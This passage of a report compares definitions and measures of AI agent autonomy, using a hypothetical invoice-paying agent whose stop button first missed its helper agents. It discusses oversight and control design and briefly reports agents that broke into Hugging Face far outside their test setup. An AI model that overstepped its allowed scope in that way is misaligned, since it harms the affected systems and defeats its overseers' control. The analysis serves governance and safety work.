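| Tracking and tracing (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven) | Control | Unknown until the company tests what the agent responds to and finds someone who understands it | Not part of either condition |
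| Mandate (Ferreira) | Autonomy | Delegated for all 12 hours | None, though every agent should have an owner who can shut it down |
| Power to interfere (Pettit) | Autonomy | Dependent on the employee's permission for at least the 8 hours at the dashboard | Creates the dependence |
| EU code of practice | Control | The company can direct and modify the agent, and the employee can shut it down for 8 hours | Provides one of the three abilities |

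## Classify the agent by other measures and record the result

The company that wanted to call its invoice agent automated could have found the word in an international standard. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022) defines an AI agent as an "automated entity" that senses its environment and takes actions to achieve its goals. But the standard defines an automated system as one that "functions without human intervention" under specified conditions, and a weapon that did so would be autonomous under the US weapons directive. A customer who read "automated" in the company's brochure and assumed that an employee checked the payments would be mistaken.

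The label is not very useful unless the company also states what it measured. Besides the power to intervene, it could measure how the agent chooses its steps, what the agent leaves for its user to do, several properties side by side, or the structure of the software.

### How the agent chooses its steps

The Defense Science Board (2016), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, calls a system automated if it follows "prescriptive rules that permit no deviations". It says an autonomous system must be able to "independently compose and select among different courses of action to accomplish goals", using what it knows about the world, itself and the situation. ASTM's similar definition also depends on whether a system can find a new course of action.

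Under the Board's earlier definition, from 2012, a capability could count as autonomy if it made a particular action "automatic" (quoted in Bornstein, 2015, *DoD Autonomy Roadmap*). A monthly salary run with fixed steps would seem to meet that definition, but it fails the 2016 one. Casanovas and Noriega (2026), in *Governance of Artificial Agency and AI Value Chains*, describe the 2016 definition as paramount in defence and cybersecurity studies for the past ten years.

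Under the 2016 definition, the invoice agent is autonomous for all twelve hours of its day because it decides for itself what to do about an invoice without an order number. An inspector could not reliably confirm this by running the same invoice through the agent several times to see whether its steps vary. A program that picked invoices at random would vary without planning anything, and a route planner may compose its answer yet return the same one every time.

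A better test is to give the agent an obstacle that nobody planned for, such as a photograph of a handwritten invoice in Danish. A program with fixed steps would reject the invoice or put it in a folder for exceptions. An agent that works out its own steps might translate it, find the order by its amount and ask a helper to check the account number.

The result still depends on judgement, because the Board does not specify how much composing is enough. It also concedes that no machine or person is autonomous in the strict sense, and it sometimes refers to "autonomous capabilities" instead of autonomous systems. That wording suits the invoice agent, which improvises when an invoice is incomplete but may compare amounts with a few lines of ordinary code.

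bidt's *Autonomous systems*, a glossary entry from a Bavarian research institute, gives a practical reason for measuring this. Fire alarms and airbags have long acted without human control, but their designers could program the response in advance. Where a task is too complex for that, even the developers can't always predict what the system will do. Someone who knows that an agent composes its own steps therefore knows that reading the program will not reveal all its behaviour. They don't yet know how much harm it could do or whether anyone can stop it.

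### Systems that could change their own goals

Under the ISO/IEC standard, a system is "autonomous" only if it is "capable of modifying its intended domain of use or goal" without outside intervention, control or oversight. A system that operates under such constraints is "heteronomous", or governed by something else. By these definitions, the invoice agent is automated and heteronomous with or without its stop button, because its goal comes from the company.

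Few systems meet this definition. In 2016 the Defense Science Board listed goal definition among the abilities that might become available only in the long term. The standard's definition of an AI system refers to "human-defined objectives", so an autonomous AI system would have to be able to abandon the objectives people gave it. bidt objects that the definition of autonomy contradicts several others in which people set the goal beforehand. One of these is by acatech, Germany's academy of engineering, which calls a system autonomous only if it reaches a predetermined goal independently, without human control or detailed programming.

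The standard's wording allows an easier way to qualify as autonomous, because changing the domain of use is enough. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 acted far outside the test OpenAI had set up for them. On a loose reading, they changed their domain of use, even if their goal stayed the same. A stricter reading is that they only strayed from their domain, since the people who build a system decide what it is intended for. The standard does not settle which reading is right, and the answer will matter more as agents gain access to more tools.

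The American and international definitions can give opposite results for the same act. The Defense Science Board defines autonomy as resulting from the delegation of a decision to an authorised entity, which acts within specific boundaries. If the invoice agent began to negotiate loans with the company's bank, it would exceed its delegated autonomy under the Board's definition, but the same step might make it autonomous under the ISO/IEC definition.

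"Heteronomous" is too broad to be informative. According to the AI Standards Hub, a British platform for standards on AI, heteronomous systems range from those under direct control to those under no external control at all. The label could apply to both an agent that nobody can stop and one that waits for a click before every payment. The Hub treats the degree of external control as a separate characteristic of automated systems, and a stop button belongs under that characteristic.

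A company that cites the standard should give the edition. The French text, ISO/IEC's *Concepts et terminologie relatifs à l'intelligence artificielle* (2022), is still in its first edition, but a corrected version came out in December 2025.

### What the user does

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, by Feng, McDonald and Zhang, defines autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user's involvement. Each of the paper's five levels corresponds to a different role for the user, and an invoice system could work at any level.

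At level 1 the user is an *operator*. The employee works through the invoices and asks the agent to find a missing order. At level 2 the user is a *collaborator* who divides the work with the agent and can take over any part of it. At level 3 the user is a *consultant*. The agent makes the plan and asks for advice. The employee can pause the agent and request changes but may have no way to take over. At level 4 the user is an *approver*, and the agent contacts the employee only when it can't continue alone or needs consent for something consequential, such as paying a new supplier.

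At level 5, the highest level, the user is an *observer* who can read the activity logs but cannot give the agent any input. Feng, McDonald and Zhang write that such an agent "comes with no means for" user involvement, yet they give it an emergency off-switch that ends all its activity. They evidently do not count stopping an agent as involvement in its work. Under a generous reading of the drone rule, the same switch would mean that the agent is not autonomous.

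The invoice agent belongs at level 5, or very close to it. The company can still change the list of suppliers, which an observer could not do, but level 4 fits worse because the agent asks nobody for approval. The original stop button also fell short of the level 5 off-switch because the helper agents kept running, though the repaired button comes closer. Neither version of the button lowers the level, because the agent seeks no more human involvement than before.

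A low level does not guarantee that a person is involved. In this framework, the user is whoever makes the initial request, which can be another AI agent. The main program assigns tasks to the invoice agent's two helpers, so it is their user. If it directed their every step, they would be at level 1, the lowest, even though no human took part in their work.

The levels also don't measure what an agent can do. Feng, McDonald and Zhang describe an agent that runs all day unsupervised but can only use a calculator. It has high autonomy, but its lack of tools gives it low agency, by which they mean the capacity to act intentionally. An agent with access to a bank account might have the same level of autonomy.

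### Testing for the level

Feng, McDonald and Zhang propose an "assisted evaluation" to find an agent's level of autonomy. The tester sets a pass mark and first runs the agent alone. If it reaches the mark on all the main tasks, it is at level 5. Otherwise the tester repeats the run with a user who approves and rejects actions, as at level 4, and then adds more help in each round until the agent passes. The agent is assigned the level at which it first passes.

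This procedure doesn't quite measure what the definition describes. Suppose the pass mark is 95 correct payments out of 100, and the invoice agent gets 92 right alone and 96 right when an employee can reject payments. The evaluation would put it at level 4, even though in service it pays all 100 invoices without asking anyone, which is level 5 by design. With slightly better software, the agent would pass alone and be rated level 5, so the less reliable version would get the lower level and perhaps lighter rules. Feng, McDonald and Zhang present the evaluation as an early idea. Until someone refines it, a company should record both how it runs the agent and how much help the agent needs.

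They also propose an "autonomy certificate". A developer would submit the agent to an outside body with an "autonomy case", which is evidence that the agent behaves at a given level and no higher. The body would run its own tests and then issue a certificate for that level. The certificate would cover only one combination of model, prompts, tools and surroundings, and the developer would have to renew it whenever any of them changed. This suits software better than a permanent label, because a company can turn a level 5 agent into a level 4 agent by requiring approval for new suppliers, without changing the model.

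Even that change may achieve less than the levels suggest. Feng, McDonald and Zhang consider the risks similar for a level 5 agent that earns revenue by itself and a level 4 agent that does so after one simple approval. Moving from level 5 to level 4 makes little difference if the approver always clicks "yes".

### Several scales at once

A single level combines factors that can vary separately. The Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) framework from NIST, the US standards institute, describes a system on three axes: its independence from people, the difficulty of its missions and the difficulty of its environment. bidt quotes the framework's definition of autonomy as a system's own ability to sense, plan, decide and act to achieve goals that its operators or another system have assigned. On goals, ALFUS therefore agrees with acatech and conflicts with ISO/IEC.

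The invoice agent would score high on independence and fairly low on mission difficulty. Its environment is harder to rate, because the documents come in only a few formats but a fraudster may have written some of them.

Averaging the scores into one number can hide important differences between systems. Suppose a rater gives the invoice agent 9 out of 10 for independence, 3 for the difficulty of its mission and 4 for the difficulty of its environment. A bomb-disposal robot that a soldier steers by hand might get 2, 7 and 7. Both average about 5.3, although the agent does an easy job alone and the robot hardly acts alone.

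In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) build similar profiles for AI agents from four properties: autonomy, efficacy (how far the agent can affect its surroundings), the complexity of its goals, and its generality. These profiles capture differences that the five user roles don't. For example, the invoice agent and a level 5 research assistant without access to any money might be equally autonomous, but the invoice agent can move 960,000 euros a day. Its generality is low because it only pays invoices.

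Another distinction helps when a company has given an agent more freedom than it can handle. Casanovas and Noriega report that Sartor and Omicini distinguish two kinds of independence. A system has capacity independence if it can do a task alone, and organisational independence if people entrust it with doing so. Capacity independence depends on the software, while the company can quickly change organisational independence. If the agent gets only 92 payments in 100 right but nobody checks them, it has more organisational independence than its capacity justifies. Sartor and Omicini warn that mismatches between the aspects of autonomy can lead to malfunctions and liabilities.

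A profile takes more work than a single level because someone has to define each scale, and two raters may disagree on all of them. A lawyer also can't use a profile to decide whether a clause about "autonomous agents" applies unless the clause states which score counts. Profiles are mainly useful for keeping readers from inferring one property from another.

### A difference in kind or in degree

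Osmond and Jego think levels of autonomy are based on a mistake. In their view, a language model becomes an agent when a developer puts it in a loop with tools, as the invoice company did. They call this a structural difference, so a chatbot and an agent do not belong on the same scale. A smaller, older model with permission to change a database has a great deal of agency in their sense, even though a huge, advanced model that only writes text has none.

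An inspector can easily check this by reading the program to see whether it contains such a loop and listing the tools it can call. It also corrects a mistake a company might make, which is to assume that an agent is safe because it uses a modest model.

The argument is less convincing as a case against degrees of autonomy. One version of the invoice agent might pay everything without asking, another might ask before payments above 10,000 euros, and a third might ask before every payment. All three run in the same loop with the same tools, so the structural test puts them in one class, yet they differ greatly in how much a person decides. Osmond and Jego describe autonomy as the absence of a human confirmation step between the model's text and the action, and a developer can add that step for any share of the actions. Autonomy is therefore a matter of degree, though being an agent may well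 be a matter of kind.

Osmond and Jego single out the EU's AI Act, saying its phrase "varying levels of autonomy" reflects a profound misunderstanding of how agents work. This criticism seems too harsh. The phrase helps determine which systems the Act covers, but the Act doesn't rank systems by level of autonomy or impose heavier duties at higher levels. Their stronger argument is that an agent's route to its goal is not fixed in advance, which makes the individual steps hard to certify.

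Graded definitions are also spreading in aviation, where the ability-to-intervene test has its clearest legal form. The British standards body's draft vocabulary for new kinds of flight (BSI, 2024) defines autonomy as a characteristic "represented by a scale" of human oversight and control. A drone that is simply non-autonomous under the EU regulation could rank fairly high on that scale.

### Liability by level

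If autonomy comes in degrees, the law could assign responsibility by degree too. Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a policy brief from a European think tank, proposes five levels of autonomy for AI agents and would shift liability from the user towards the developers as the level rises. The proposal follows British law on self-driving cars, which protects the person in the driving seat once the car drives itself. Interface reasons that people should be responsible for harm they could have prevented.

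The proposal would affect the standard of care that a court expects, and perhaps the type of liability. Interface thinks that level 5 agents might be risky enough for strict liability. Whether level 4 agents are would depend on their built-in checks, such as requiring a person to approve transactions, so developers would have a reason to include them.

The brief is inconsistent about who is likely to be liable for harm caused by a level 3 agent. In its summary, responsibility begins to shift from users to developers at levels 3 and 4, but in the main text users are still more likely to be liable at level 3.

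The invoice agent is also hard to place on this scale because each level combines the breadth of the task with the degree of control. Interface associates levels 1 and 2 with a few narrow tasks and levels 4 and 5 with broad, open-ended goals. The agent's single narrow task puts it near the bottom of the scale, but it works without anyone's approval, which puts it near the top.

The company may also count as a developer, not just a user. Interface counts both those who build the model and those who supply the software around it as developers, and the invoice company built that software itself. At a high level of autonomy, some of the liability would therefore move from the company as user to the company as developer. The model's supplier might bear the rest.

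A stop button complicates the proposal because, if liability follows control and the button counts as control, adding it moves liability back to the user. A developer could supply a stop button that nobody has time to press and then argue that the customer should have pressed it, which would make the customer's employee a liability sponge. Interface partly guards against this by asking whether users can reasonably exercise effective control. A court could answer that only with evidence about how far the stop reaches and how long it takes.

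A further limit, according to Interface, is that no authority approves AI agents before they go into service, as one does for self-driving cars in Britain, so users have to take more care in choosing an agent. Interface also warns that people might run highly autonomous agents carelessly if they expected somebody else to pay for the damage, so it wants neither side to be completely free of liability. It admits that the British car rules had produced little evidence when it wrote, since no self-driving cars were yet in use under them.

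### The invoice agent under each measure

The table compares the measures and gives the invoice agent's result for each. The stop button affects none of the results, except possibly who is liable in Interface's scheme.

| Measure | Evidence it needs | Result for the invoice agent | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composing courses of action (Defense Science Board, ASTM) | Its response to obstacles that nobody planned for | Autonomous for 12 hours | No threshold for how much composing is enough |
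| Changing its own domain or goal (ISO/IEC) | Whether it can take on a new task or goal without outside control | Automated and heteronomous | Hardly any system is autonomous, so it separates few agents from one another |
| Role of the user (*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*) | Logs of what the user did, and tests with and without help | Level 5, observer | The user may be another AI agent; possible harm does not count |
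| Three axes (ALFUS) | Separate ratings for independence, mission and environment | High independence, easy mission, partly hostile environment | No single class, and an average misleads |
| Agent profile (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel) | Separate ratings for four properties | High autonomy and efficacy, simple goal, low generality | Two raters may disagree on every property |
| Loop with tools (Osmond and Jego) | The program and its list of permissions | An agent | The same result if a person approves every payment |
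| Liability level (Interface) | Breadth of the task, control by the user, access to outside systems | Low by its task, high by its independence | Combines properties that can differ |

If a company wants one measure besides the legal test it must meet, the user's role seems the most useful. The company can check that role in its own logs, and a customer can learn from it what the agent's users do day to day. The company should also record what the agent has access to, because the five roles don't cover that.

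### A record that survives a change of rule

Whatever measure the company chooses, "automated" or "level 5" alone will mislead somebody. A short record of the facts can let a reader work out the label under another rule. The record below applies the stricter wording the company might put in a contract. It assumes that the company has repaired and tested its button, the employee is trained, and a colleague takes over at lunch.

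| Entry | Invoice agent |
|---|---|
| Rule and wording | Company policy: an agent is autonomous whenever no trained person assigned to it is at a control that can halt it |
| Function and hours | Pays suppliers' invoices from 08:00 to 20:00; 480 payments and 960,000 euros a day |
| How it chooses its steps | The model chooses them for each invoice; the company's instruction is to pay those that match the orders |
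| Decisions a person took | None of the 480 payments; the company set the goal and the condition |
| Level of autonomy | Level 5 of 5, observer, for all 12 hours |
| Stop: place and hours | One button on the dashboard, with an employee present from 09:00 to 17:00 |
| Stop: tested reach | Ends the main process and both helpers, holds the queue and cancels the bank key; none of 12 one-euro test transfers left the account. It cannot recall a payment already sent |
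| Stop: tested time | 16.5 minutes on average from the start of a fault during staffed hours, or about 22,000 euros; the employee caught planted false invoices in half of the checks |
| Finding under the rule | Not autonomous from 09:00 to 17:00; autonomous for the other 4 hours, with 160 payments worth 320,000 euros |
| What would change the finding | An evening shift, an absent employee, a broken button, or a new helper that the button does not reach |

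The stop and the level of autonomy have separate entries because the company can change either one alone. If it hired someone to watch the agent in the evening, the finding for those hours would change from autonomous to not autonomous, but the agent would still be at level 5 and people would decide no more of the payments than before. If it made the agent ask before each payment, the level would fall to 4 and the stop button would not change. A single entry for "human oversight" would not distinguish these two changes.

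The recorded facts also remain useful when the rule changes. A buyer whose contract copied the Defense Science Board's definition would look at how the agent chooses its steps and find it autonomous throughout the day. A data protection officer who wanted to know whether a refusal to pay a freelance translator was solely automated would check which decisions a person made. Both could use the record without inspecting the agent again, but they couldn't rely on the company's own finding.

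Some entries need more than a yes or a no. ISO/IEC's *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), a technical specification, covers the process of transferring control and its cost. The invoice company could therefore note who takes over after a stop, since that person would have to deal with the held transfers and then pay 40 invoices an hour by hand. An employee who dreads that work may hesitate to press the button. The note should also mention the scheduled job that restarts the agent at 08:00, even though the restarted agent would have no valid bank key.

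The record should also include the date of the stop button's last test. The EU's Machinery Regulation defines autonomous mobile machinery as having a mode in which all the essential safety functions work without an operator's permanent interaction. bidt points out that such a machine would stop being autonomous as soon as one of those functions failed, though it would be more natural to say it had stopped being safe. Conversely, the company's rule would make an agent autonomous as soon as its stop button broke, and nobody would know until the next test.

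Feng, McDonald and Zhang's rule for renewing certificates is a good guide to when the company should review the record. The company should do so when the agent gets a new tool or helper, which already requires a fresh test of the stop, and when the model or the staff rota changes. The company controls most of these events, but its supplier may update the model overnight, so their contract should require the supplier to give notice.
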